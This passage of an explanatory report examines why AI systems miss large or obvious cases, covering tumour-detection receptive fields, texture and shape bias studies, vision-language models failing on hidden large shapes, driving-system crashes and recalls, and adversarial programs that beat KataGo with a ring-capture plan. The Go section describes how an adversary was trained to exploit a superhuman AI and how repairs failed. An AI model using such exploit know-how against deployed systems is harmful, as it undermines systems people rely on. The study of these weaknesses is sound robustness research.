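| 160 voxels | 125 | 0.893 |
| 288 voxels | 225 | 0.897 |
| 354 voxels | 276 | 0.897 |
| 384 voxels | 300 | 0.872 |

The score rose slightly as the patch widened, then fell at the widest setting. Sato and Kido did not adjust other settings, such as the learning rate, which may explain the fall. Healthy organs are also in roughly the same place in every patient, so a network may need less context to outline them than to recognise the middle of a tumour. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much a larger patch would help with large tumours.

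Transformers widen the receptive field more directly. A transformer divides its input into small parts and computes each output as a weighted sum over all of them. The output at the centre of a tumour can therefore use information from healthy tissue at the edge after a single layer, provided both are in the same patch. Training still determines the weights, so a transformer trained only on small nodules may not use distant tissue well.

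Memory also limits transformers. If a transformer compares every part of a patch with every other part, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of parts. Doubling each side of a 3D patch gives 8 times as many parts and 64 times as many comparisons. Developers therefore often restrict comparisons to smaller windows, which brings back some of the limits on context.

Neither change can recover a tumour that the organ mask has removed, and masks still seem to cause misses in current products. In 2026, *Identifying a Critical Blind Spot* reported that commercial lung systems often missed nodules touching the lung lining. The paper says this is likely because software can crop out such a nodule when it smooths the lung's border to remove the chest wall.

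## Do neural networks rely on small details instead of the whole?

Neural networks rely partly on small details instead of the whole. Image-recognition networks can often name an object from fragments of it, and vision-language models often miss a large shape hidden under fine detail. But how much a network depends on detail varies with its training, and nobody seems to have tested whether this dependence makes software miss large tumours.

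A network whose receptive field covers a whole tumour can still base its output on small pieces of it, much as someone might identify a cat from a patch of fur. A piece that size can contain a whole small nodule, including its edge, but only part of a large tumour.

### Photographs in pieces

The idea gained support from experiments with ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network called BagNet. It scores each small square of a picture separately for every category and then averages the scores, so the result doesn't depend on how the squares fit together. A picture of five loose wheels would therefore get a higher score for "bicycle" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

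BagNet did well anyway. Using squares 33 pixels wide, each about 2% of the picture's area, it ranked the right category among its top five for 87.6% of photographs. ResNet-50, an ordinary network of similar design, reaches about 93%. Some of the details BagNet used had little to do with the object. It often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because photographs of tench usually show someone holding one up.

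Small details are therefore enough to classify most ImageNet photographs, but ordinary networks might still use more than that. To test this, Brendel and Bethge scrambled the photographs to destroy overall shape but keep local texture. The accuracy of VGG-16, an older network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the scrambled pictures much harder.

They also covered parts of each picture, one at a time and all together. For VGG-16, when the parts were more than about 30 pixels apart, the combined effect closely tracked the sum of the separate effects, as it would if the network just added up details. This was less true of deeper, more accurate networks, so even in 2019 the better networks made more use of how distant parts fit together.

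### Shape against texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tested silhouettes and outline drawings, which networks recognised much less well than people did. Distribution shift could have caused this gap, since the networks had trained on photographs. The researchers therefore used software to repaint a photograph of one object with the surface pattern of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They tested people and four networks on the same 1,280 pictures from 16 categories.

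Some answers matched neither the shape nor the texture. Among the rest, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks chose it between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time.

Training could reverse this preference. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and trained a new ResNet-50 on these images. It classified by shape 81% of the time. The repainting seems to have made small details much less useful. A BagNet limited to squares 9 pixels wide scored 70.0% when trained and tested on ordinary photographs, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on repainted ones. ResNet-50's design therefore allowed it to learn shapes, but it did not need them to do well on ordinary photographs.

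### Familiar objects at odd angles

Networks also do badly when a familiar object appears at an unfamiliar angle. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) generated pictures from detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic scenes, such as a school bus and a traffic light. Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet, correctly identified about 83% of the pictures showing ordinary views. When the researchers chose the position and rotation at random, its median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%. Turning an object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees could change a right answer into a wrong one.

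The 3% figure probably exaggerates the gap between the network and people. Some of the random views showed an object far away or in poor light, and the researchers did not measure how well people did on the same pictures. But people could recognise many of the objects that the network got wrong.

The network was right much more often when the object was close to the camera and so looked large, which is the opposite of finding small things and missing big ones. The experiment also can't show whether the network relied on details or on overall form, because rotating an object changes both. It is better evidence that networks do badly on unusual cases of any size. Adding odd views of the 30 objects to the training set did not help much with other objects of the same kinds.

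### Removing one cue at a time

Many researchers concluded from the repainted pictures that convolutional networks are biased towards texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They point out that the borrowed texture often brings colour and pieces of outline with it. It also covers the background, so a picture can contain more evidence for the texture than for the shape. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

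Their own test removes one kind of information at a time and measures how far accuracy falls, so each picture has only one defensible answer. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into 9 or 36 pieces and shuffled them. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps most edges. They tested 20 people and 12 networks on 800 pictures from the same 16 categories. The table shows the share of their original accuracy that people and four of the networks kept.

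| | 9 pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Smoothing the texture reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth, while shuffling 36 pieces of each image reduced it by nearly three-quarters. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the shapes of an object's parts, rather than on texture.

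The basic network still relies on pieces, since it lost only 17% of its accuracy when shuffling nine pieces destroyed each object's overall outline. Each of the nine pieces is about 75 pixels wide, a third of the picture's width, and each of the 36 is about 37 pixels wide, a sixth. The network therefore seems to rely mostly on parts that fit within the larger pieces but not the smaller ones. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, which may explain some of the loss. But people lost less than 4% with nine pieces, so they did not need the overall outline for these pictures either.

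Training again made a large difference. The ResNet-50 with modern training kept more than twice as much accuracy after the 36-piece shuffle as the same design with basic training. CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with captions, came within a percentage point of people.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found further problems with the repainted pictures, many of which are hard for anyone to recognise. When networks could choose from all their categories, they named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21%, on average. When the researchers counted only a preselected set of categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. For the same pictures and networks, shape therefore made up about 16% of the answers that matched either shape or texture with the first method and 40% with the second.

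Kim and colleagues also made new pictures with clearer cues, in which networks recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. The remaining gap is hard to interpret because the shapes and textures came from different categories. Kim and colleagues also criticise Burgert and colleagues for not fully accounting for fine texture, so the dispute is unresolved.

Evidence from photographs is a weak guide to lung software, because none of these pictures resembles a CT scan and what a network relies on also depends on its task. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five collections of medical images, shuffling generally did less harm than it did with ordinary photographs. Removing colour caused a large drop in performance for most collections, but not for chest X-rays, which are already greyscale.

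### Blurred mammograms

*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) compared neural networks with radiologists on mammograms. The researchers blurred 720 examinations to different degrees, asked ten radiologists to judge whether each breast contained cancer, and ran two kinds of network on the same images. If blurring makes radiologists or networks worse at separating cancers from other cases, it probably removed detail they were using.

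For masses and other soft-tissue lesions, blurring had almost no effect on the radiologists but made the networks worse. For microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium), it made both worse, so the researchers could not conclude that people and networks use different features to find them.

Seven radiologists then marked up to three of the most suspicious areas on each image from 120 of the examinations. For soft-tissue lesions, blurring everything outside these areas hurt the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image, while blurring only the marked areas hurt it much less. Most of the detail the networks used was therefore scattered across parts of the breast that the radiologists did not find suspicious.

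Networks retrained on blurred mammograms separated soft-tissue cancers from other cases about as well as the original networks did on sharp ones, so the original networks had depended on detail they did not need. This result is based on only about 30 soft-tissue cancers, and the researchers do not break it down by size.

According to the university's announcement, published by ecancer as *Radiologists, AI systems show differences in breast-cancer screenings, new case study finds* (2022), the radiologists relied mainly on brightness and shape. The experiment showed only that they could manage without fine detail, and did not test this claim directly.

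In an earlier version of the paper, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020) offered the related hypothesis that networks use the borders of soft-tissue lesions, which blurring removes, while radiologists use the bright interiors, which remain. Their own results seem to conflict with this, because blurring the areas that radiologists marked had little effect, and those areas should contain most of a suspicious lesion's border.

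Detail outside the obvious areas may be meaningful, and radiologists may be able to use it too. In *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, Raat and Evans (2023) did the reverse experiment, removing the broad patterns of light and dark and keeping the detail. At two of four filter strengths, 34 expert radiologists became better at recognising normal-looking mammograms of women who would develop cancer two or three years later. Chance may have played a part, because a filter strength between those two made their overall performance worse.

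### Large shapes hidden under fine detail

Vision-language models show some of the most striking failures on large shapes. An image generator can arrange the light and dark areas of an ordinary scene, such as a mountain lake, so that they also form a large word or the outline of a cat. People can usually find the hidden picture by squinting or stepping back.

In *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) made 112 of these images and used them to test 11 models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they asked whether an image contained anything hidden, no model scored above 5.36%, and eight of the 11 scored zero. Even when the question named the hidden word or object, the best score was 10.71%. The researchers then shrank the images from at least 512 pixels along one side to between 32 and 128 pixels, and the models named 91% to 100% of the hidden words and objects.

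Shrinking an image adds no information, so the original images contained everything the models needed. However, the models could not use that information at full size.

Models from late 2025 had the same weakness. *SMSP* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with ten people on images 1,000 pixels wide that hid digits, letters and Chinese characters of three sizes. The table gives accuracy for characters hidden in patterned noise.

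| | Large characters | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-4.5V | 1.3% | 26.3% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7% | 17.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.9% | 16.4% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.6% | 11.4% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1% | 2.9% | 26.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.4% | 1.7% | 0.3% |

In one experiment, five of six models found small characters far more often than large ones, while people found nearly all of both.

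The researchers varied character size by using longer or shorter strings of characters, so string length differed too. The large characters were also somewhat harder for the models to read on a plain white background, but the models still read 75% to 95% of them there. In realistic scenes, no model scored above 13.3% at any size.

Tu and colleagues blame the fine patterns in the background. They measured which areas of an image had the most influence inside an image encoder, the part of a vision-language model that processes pictures. Nearly all of these areas lay on the characters when the background was plain, compared with 59.6% in the images with hidden characters. Filtering out fine detail raised the share to 73.7%, and combining filtering with shrinking raised it to 88.3%. When the researchers gave Qwen3-VL-8B several filtered and shrunken copies of each image, its overall accuracy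 rose from 13.0% to 84.0%.

Shrinking the images does not always work as well as it did for Li and colleagues. In *ControlTrace*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) shrank 84 of the same images and tested a different model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Accuracy rose from about 4% to between 14% and 57%, depending on the final size and whether the image hid text or an object. Stricter scoring may explain some of the gap. Li and colleagues accepted a general answer such as "face", whereas the automatic scoring in the later test could require a specific name.

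Liu and colleagues also made 3,000 new images with hidden outlines of animals and objects. Shrinking these raised accuracy only from 6% to 19%, but blurring them, which removes fine detail without changing their size, raised it to about 35%. Fine detail therefore seems to be a large part of the obstacle. The researchers picked the best amount of blur using the same images, so the 35% is probably a little high. Some failures may also involve shapes that people would miss, since a third of the outlines were fainter than the level Li and colleagues considered visible to people.

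Liu and colleagues then trained a small convolutional network to recover the hidden shape and passed its output to the vision-language model, which named 60% of the outlines. None of those outlines had been in the small network's training set. A convolutional network can therefore learn to pick out large, faint shapes under distracting detail if trained to do so.

None of these tests covers a model newer than late 2025. Stronger models may do better, particularly if they can blur or shrink an image before answering.

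### What this could explain about large tumours

Suppose a lung detector bases its output mainly on round windows about 10 mm wide. An 8 mm nodule fits inside one, with its whole edge and a little dark lung around it. A round tumour 80 mm across does not. In a slice through its middle, the part that lies more than 5 mm from the edge makes up about three-quarters of its area:

(70 / 80)² ≈ 0.77

A window centred anywhere in that part contains only solid tissue. The other windows contain a short, nearly straight piece of edge that could just as well belong to the chest wall.

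This would explain why the Basel algorithm had trouble with tumours on the lung lining and why the liver system had trouble with the centres of big tumours. But narrow training ranges, organ masks and small receptive fields would cause much the same failures, so neither system's results require a further explanation.

Results from mammography are evidence against the idea that relying on detail generally causes AI systems to miss large cases. The networks that Makino and colleagues tested depended on fine detail, yet most of the breast cancers that commercial software misses seem to be small. The comparison is imperfect because the commercial products were different systems.

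The hidden pictures are also a poor model of a tumour on a CT scan. They are difficult because strong fine patterns cover a faint large shape, whereas a tumour surrounded by lung is a bright object on a dark background. A faint mass behind the ribs on a chest X-ray is a closer match.

No study cited here links reliance on local detail directly to missed lung tumours. Researchers could test the link by rerunning a detector on two altered copies of each scan in which it missed a large tumour. Blurring one copy would remove fine detail without changing the tumour's size. Shrinking the other to a quarter of its width would make an 80 mm tumour appear 20 mm across. If the detector found the tumour in the blurred copy, fine detail was probably the obstacle. If it found the tumour only in the shrunken copy, the more likely cause would be the range of tumour sizes in its training data or its preset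 box sizes. Neither change would be likely to help if the organ mask had cut out the tumour.

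## Do driving systems miss large obstacles?

Driving systems have hit large obstacles in plain view, including a truck trailer and a city bus. But in most of the well-documented crashes, the car seems to have detected the object and then misjudged it or reacted too late. Investigators also blamed inattentive drivers for some of the worst crashes. Nobody seems to have published the data needed to tell whether these systems miss large obstacles more often than small ones.

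Like many lung detectors, a driving system works in stages, and it can fail at any of them:

- **Sensing:** cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) pick up a signal from the object.
- **Filtering:** software discards signals that probably do not come from a real obstacle.
- **Classification:** software estimates what the object is and how much it would matter to hit it.
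- **Prediction:** software estimates where the object will be over the next few seconds.

Who is supposed to watch the road also matters. Tesla's Autopilot steers and brakes, but a person has to supervise it and take over when necessary. The Waymo and Cruise cars in the crashes below were robotaxis, built to drive with nobody at the wheel.

| Crash | Stage that failed | Main explanation from investigators or the company |
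|---|---|---|
| Tesla and crossing trailer, 2016 | Sensing, filtering or classification (the car recorded no detection) | The truck driver did not give way and the Tesla driver was not paying attention |
| Teslas and emergency vehicles, up to 2022 | Unclear, though most of the cars gave a late warning | Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive |
| Cruise car and articulated bus, 2023 | Prediction | The software wrongly inferred that the bus was still moving forward |
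| Waymo cars and towed pickup, 2023 | Prediction | The pickup was travelling at an unusual angle |
| Waymo car and utility pole, 2024 | Classification | The software gave the pole a low damage score |

### A trailer across the road

On 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S on Autopilot. The truck and its trailer were about 22 m long, the weather was clear and the sun was behind the car. The two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). Neither the Tesla nor its driver braked. The car went under the trailer at 74 mph (119 km/h), and the impact sheared off its roof and killed its driver.

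The car's records contained no sign that it had detected the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. The NTSB concluded that the system "was not designed to, and did not" identify a truck crossing its path. Tesla had built the car's collision warning and emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane.

This was normal at the time. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, found no defect. It surveyed a dozen manufacturers, and none had designed its automatic brakes for crossing traffic. On a test track, the Tesla avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither it nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a vehicle crossing in front.

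The crash is therefore better evidence of a deliberate design limit than of distribution shift. The Basel test on large tumours is similar in this respect, but the researchers knew about the limit, and the Tesla driver may not have. The owner's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways with entry and exit ramps, yet the car let him use it on a road with ordinary junctions. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of his last trip and detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

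The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the system let the Tesla driver stop paying attention for long periods.

In 2019, another Tesla driver died under a crossing trailer in Delray Beach, Florida. The NTSB gave a similar cause, and this time it also criticised Tesla for failing to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for.

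### Why radar software may ignore stationary objects

Some driving software deliberately discards radar signals from objects that are not moving. Radar measures how far away an object is and how fast the gap to it is closing. If a car travels at 30 m/s behind another doing 25 m/s, the gap closes at 5 m/s, and the software can identify the object ahead as a moving vehicle. The gap to a parked fire engine closes at 30 m/s, but so does the gap to bridges, road signs and metal covers in the road.

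A radar could tell the fire engine from the bridge by position, but many car radars measure direction only roughly and height poorly or not at all. A beam 4 degrees wide covers about 7 m at a distance of 100 m, or roughly two lanes. A car that passes one bridge or overhead sign per mile and brakes hard for 1% of them would brake needlessly about once every 100 miles, which could cause a crash with the car behind. Developers can avoid this by making the car ignore radar signals from stationary objects unless a camera confirms them, but the car may then ignore a real obstacle.

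A trailer crossing at a right angle can also look stationary to radar, because it moves neither towards the car nor away from it. This could have contributed to the Florida crash, but the NTSB did not attribute the crash to it.

If the software in the Tesla in that crash could not classify an object in the car's path as a vehicle, the emergency brakes would act only if both the camera and the radar detected the object. Suppose the camera detects 90% of such objects and the radar 80%, and their errors are independent. Requiring both sensors to agree would detect 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the objects, while accepting either would detect 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 98%. If each sensor also raises a false alarm at 1% of harmless locations, requiring both cuts the false alarm rate to 0.01%, while accepting either raises it to about 2%.

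False alarms are a problem in practice. NHTSA investigated complaints that Teslas had slowed suddenly, for whatever reason, at higher speeds with nothing ahead. It closed the case partly because it had found little danger to drivers.

### Parked emergency vehicles

*Tesla Autopilot hit with probe for crashing into first-responder vehicles* (Krisher, 2021) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation of 765,000 Teslas in August 2021 after a series of crashes at emergency scenes. A fire engine or police car with flashing lights is a very obvious obstacle.

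By June 2022, the investigation covered 16 of these crashes. Most of the cars warned their drivers just before impact, and the emergency brakes at least slowed the car in about half the cases, according to Fortune (2022). Most of the cars had therefore detected something, but very late. Fortune reports that in the crashes with video, drivers should have been able to see the emergency vehicles an average of eight seconds before impact. At 65 mph, a car covers about 230 m in that time.

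The late warnings do not show which stage caused the delay. The sensors may have picked up the vehicle late, or the software may have received a signal early and discarded it. Distribution shift is a plausible explanation, because a fire engine parked across a lane is rare compared with moving traffic, but these findings do not test it.

NHTSA's official conclusion was about the drivers and how Tesla's software supervised them. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the NHTSA report that closed the investigation, covers 956 crashes of all kinds. The agency set aside 489 of them for reasons such as too little data or the other vehicle being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467 (45%), the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or other obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. In the other 256, the Tesla left the road because the driver had accidentally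 switched off the automatic steering or because the surface was slippery.

NHTSA decided that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it and did too little to keep them attentive. In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot, about two million in the US, to improve the warnings. In April 2024, NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

A better warning might make a driver look up in time, but it would not help the software recognise a fire engine.

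### Wrong predictions about a bus and a pickup

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of a San Francisco bus at about 10 mph. The bus was articulated, meaning that it had two sections joined by a flexible connection. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) sets out what happened:

1. The bus pulled out of a stop in front of the car, and the software detected both sections.
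2. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one.
3. The software continued to estimate where the hidden front section was going, and concluded that it was still moving forward.
4. It expected the rear section to follow the front one.
5. The bus slowed down, and the car braked too late.

The software had correctly classified the bus as one that could bend (Autoblog, 2023), and this contributed to the error. It would presumably have braked sooner if it had treated the rear section as an ordinary vehicle and relied on what the sensors could still detect.

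A wrong prediction needs to last only a few seconds to cause a crash. Suppose a car follows 10 m behind a bus, both at 9 m/s (20 mph), and the bus brakes at 2 m/s². If the car does not slow down, it will hit the bus after √(2 × 10 / 2) ≈ 3.2 seconds.

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said the company did not expect its cars to hit the back of a city bus "under any conditions", according to Claims Journal (2023). The cars must often have driven near articulated buses in San Francisco, so the software had probably encountered them before, but the sequence of events was rare. The fault arrived with a software release ten weeks before the crash, so it may have been a programming mistake rather than a gap in the training data. Cruise updated all its cars two days after the crash and recalled the faulty software, which was on 300 vehicles.

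A stronger example of distribution shift occurred in Phoenix on 11 December 2023, when a Waymo car hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The pickup was at an angle to the tow truck and partly in the next lane. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes both collisions to a wrong prediction of how the pickup would move. A towed vehicle normally follows the one pulling it, but the wheels on this pickup's rearmost axle were turned, so it kept travelling at an angle and to one side. Waymo called such a combination exceptionally rare. A human driver could have avoided the pickup just by staying clear of the space it occupied.

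The second collision also shows why a rare weakness can matter more in a fleet than in one driver. Both cars ran the same software, so the second was likely to repeat the first one's mistake. Two human drivers would be less likely to make the same mistake. Nobody was hurt. Waymo updated the software and then issued a recall covering 444 vehicles.

### A pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley. It was travelling at 8 mph, according to The Robot Report. The car had detected the pole, because its software had given the pole a "damage score". Waymo does not define this score, but it presumably estimates how much harm a collision would do, so that the car stops for a pole but not for a plastic bag.

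Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a crash:

- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface.
- The software gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

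The low score was a classification failure, but a better map could have prevented the crash even if the score had stayed low. Waymo changed both the map and the software, and recalled 672 vehicles. Utility poles are common, so the pole's position may have been more unusual than its appearance. But Waymo does not explain why the score was low, so the cause could be the training data, a written rule or something else.

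In June 2024, the same week Waymo announced the recall, NHTSA said it had sought more information about other collisions between Waymo cars and stationary objects, according to The Washington Times (2024).

### Recalls and investigations up to late 2026

Waymo's most recent recalls involve road closures rather than single obstacles. In June 2026, it recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because the software reportedly could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes some cars driving past ramp-closure signs.

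Between 1 October and 9 November, Waymo cars were involved in 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company then suspended freeway trips nationwide. On 20 November, it issued two recalls, one for closed lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Each apparently covered its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

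None of the 11 incidents involved a collision or an injury, so the cars may have detected the cones, signs and vehicles well enough to avoid hitting them but failed to recognise that together they marked a closed lane. A competent driver would recognise such a closure at once, so these are obvious cases even if the cars missed no large object.

Regulators are still investigating Tesla. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.88 million cars with Full Self-Driving, a more advanced system that still requires supervision. Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) reports that the agency was reviewing 58 incidents, including 14 crashes. In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction on a red light. An October 2024 investigation concerned four crashes in poor visibility, where sensing is more likely to be a problem.

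In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver was reportedly using driver assistance, and NHTSA opened an investigation, according to ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026). The early reports do not establish whether the software or the driver was at fault.

The clearest sensing failures occurred at parking speed and involved Tesla's Summon feature, which moves a car through a car park with no one driving. Electrek reports that in at least two cases, snow covered the cameras, the system did not detect the blockage, and the car hit a parked vehicle.

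### Crashes per mile

Waymo publishes enough data to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo also estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a serious injury or death, per million miles | 0.01 | 0.21 |
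| Crashes with any reported injury, per million miles | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Single-vehicle crashes with an injury | 2 | 72 |
| Single-vehicle crashes that set off an airbag | 0 | 54 |
| Front-to-rear crashes with an injury | 88 | 169 |

The single-vehicle crashes are the most relevant because they include cars that hit poles, walls and trees. If Waymo's software often failed to detect them at speed, some of the resulting crashes would have set off an airbag. No single-vehicle crash did so in 271.3 million miles, so the true rate is very probably below 6% of the human rate (about 3 / 54). The front-to-rear figures are harder to interpret because they include cases where another driver hit the Waymo car from behind.

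These are Waymo's own figures, though other researchers can check them against the crash reports it must file with NHTSA. The human figures exclude freeways, so we can learn little from the comparison about the roads where Waymo had its trouble in 2026. Waymo's low rate also doesn't prove that its software recognises obstacles better than people do. Human drivers hit poles and trees partly because some are drunk, asleep or speeding, and software avoids those problems regardless of how well it recognises poles.

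The table also leaves out minor failures, such as the collisions with the pole and the towed pickup, because they injured nobody.

### Obstacles hit and obstacles avoided

For Tesla's systems, the public record consists mostly of crashes, without the number of obstacles that the cars avoided. Both numbers are necessary to calculate how often a system fails:

miss rate = obstacles hit / (obstacles hit + obstacles avoided)

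The 16 crashes would mean a miss rate of 0.16% if Teslas on Autopilot had approached 10,000 emergency vehicles that were in their way, and 0.0016% if they had approached a million. In 2017, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report the miles driven with such systems switched on, which would at least make it possible to calculate a crash rate per mile.

NHTSA found that "a fraction of 1%" of millions of Summon sessions led to an incident, according to Electrek. These figures are too vague to show much about the number of incidents, which could still be large. Even 0.1% of two million sessions would be 2,000 incidents.

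Crash counts can also make a supervised system look better than it is. If the software misses a parked fire engine but the driver brakes in time, there is no crash to report.

A list of crashes cannot show that driving software misses large objects more often than small ones. Hitting a truck can kill someone and lead to a federal investigation, while hitting a small piece of debris usually does neither. The software could miss small objects much more often, and the best-known crashes would still involve trucks, buses and fire engines.

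## Do game-playing programs and language models fail on easy cases?

Both kinds of system fail on easy cases, but mostly on ones that people went looking for. Go programs stronger than any human have lost to a plan that an amateur could have stopped. The best language models of late 2026 help prove famous theorems but still get some elementary questions wrong, mostly about pictures. In both fields, researchers usually chose the cases because a system had failed on them, so these tests don't show how common such failures are in ordinary use.

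### How Go programs lose a ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19 by 19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

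KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning, then searches through possible continuations before it moves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary program trained only to beat KataGo. The adversary learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group, and then to surround the ring from outside. KataGo failed to defend the ring until it was too late.

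| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. It still lost most of the games when it searched 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

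The adversary was weak at Go in general and lost to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and used the same plan without a computer's help. He beat a top-ranked KataGo program in over 90% of their games on a public server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

In games it lost this way, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. A user would therefore have had no more warning than a doctor whose software flags nothing on a scan that shows a mass.

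Finding these positions took the adversary about 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor, 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Dangerous rings must be rare in ordinary games, or someone would probably have noticed earlier.

### Was the ring too large or the wrong shape?

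KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on larger groups. For example, a network might pass a running count of a group's empty neighbouring points from stone to stone. If the group forms a closed ring, the count could go round and include the same points twice.

KataGo's network is convolutional, so it analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go program with a transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly, to test whether the convolutional design caused the weakness. The program reached the level of top human players but had the same weakness, and even misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

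Wang and colleagues had also compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, so that the ring was closed in one and open in the other. The activity was similar up to the network's 25th layer and then differed sharply in a few places. Both results suggest that the closed shape matters more than the number of stones.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause. KataGo learns by playing against itself, so if it hasn't learned to attack a ring, it won't learn to defend one. This would be distribution shift, but they did not test this explanation by training a program another way.

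### Repairs that did not last

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that a small share of games, at first 0.08%, started from positions with threatened rings. The original adversary then won almost no games. But each time researchers trained the adversary further against a repaired version, it learned another way to win.

Tseng and colleagues also tried a broader repair. Over nine rounds, they trained an adversary to beat KataGo and then trained KataGo to resist it. The table shows how new adversaries did against each repaired program.

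| Repair | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer instead of convolutional network | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds did help. A different adversary, trained from an early starting point, won 81% of its games when the repaired program searched 512 positions per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

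All the adversaries in the table used rings, which differed in size or in the stones inside them. People found the variations about equally easy to deal with, but the networks did not carry over what they had learned from one variation to the next. Another adversary, which didn't use a ring, won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move. It got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions stopped KataGo from recapturing.

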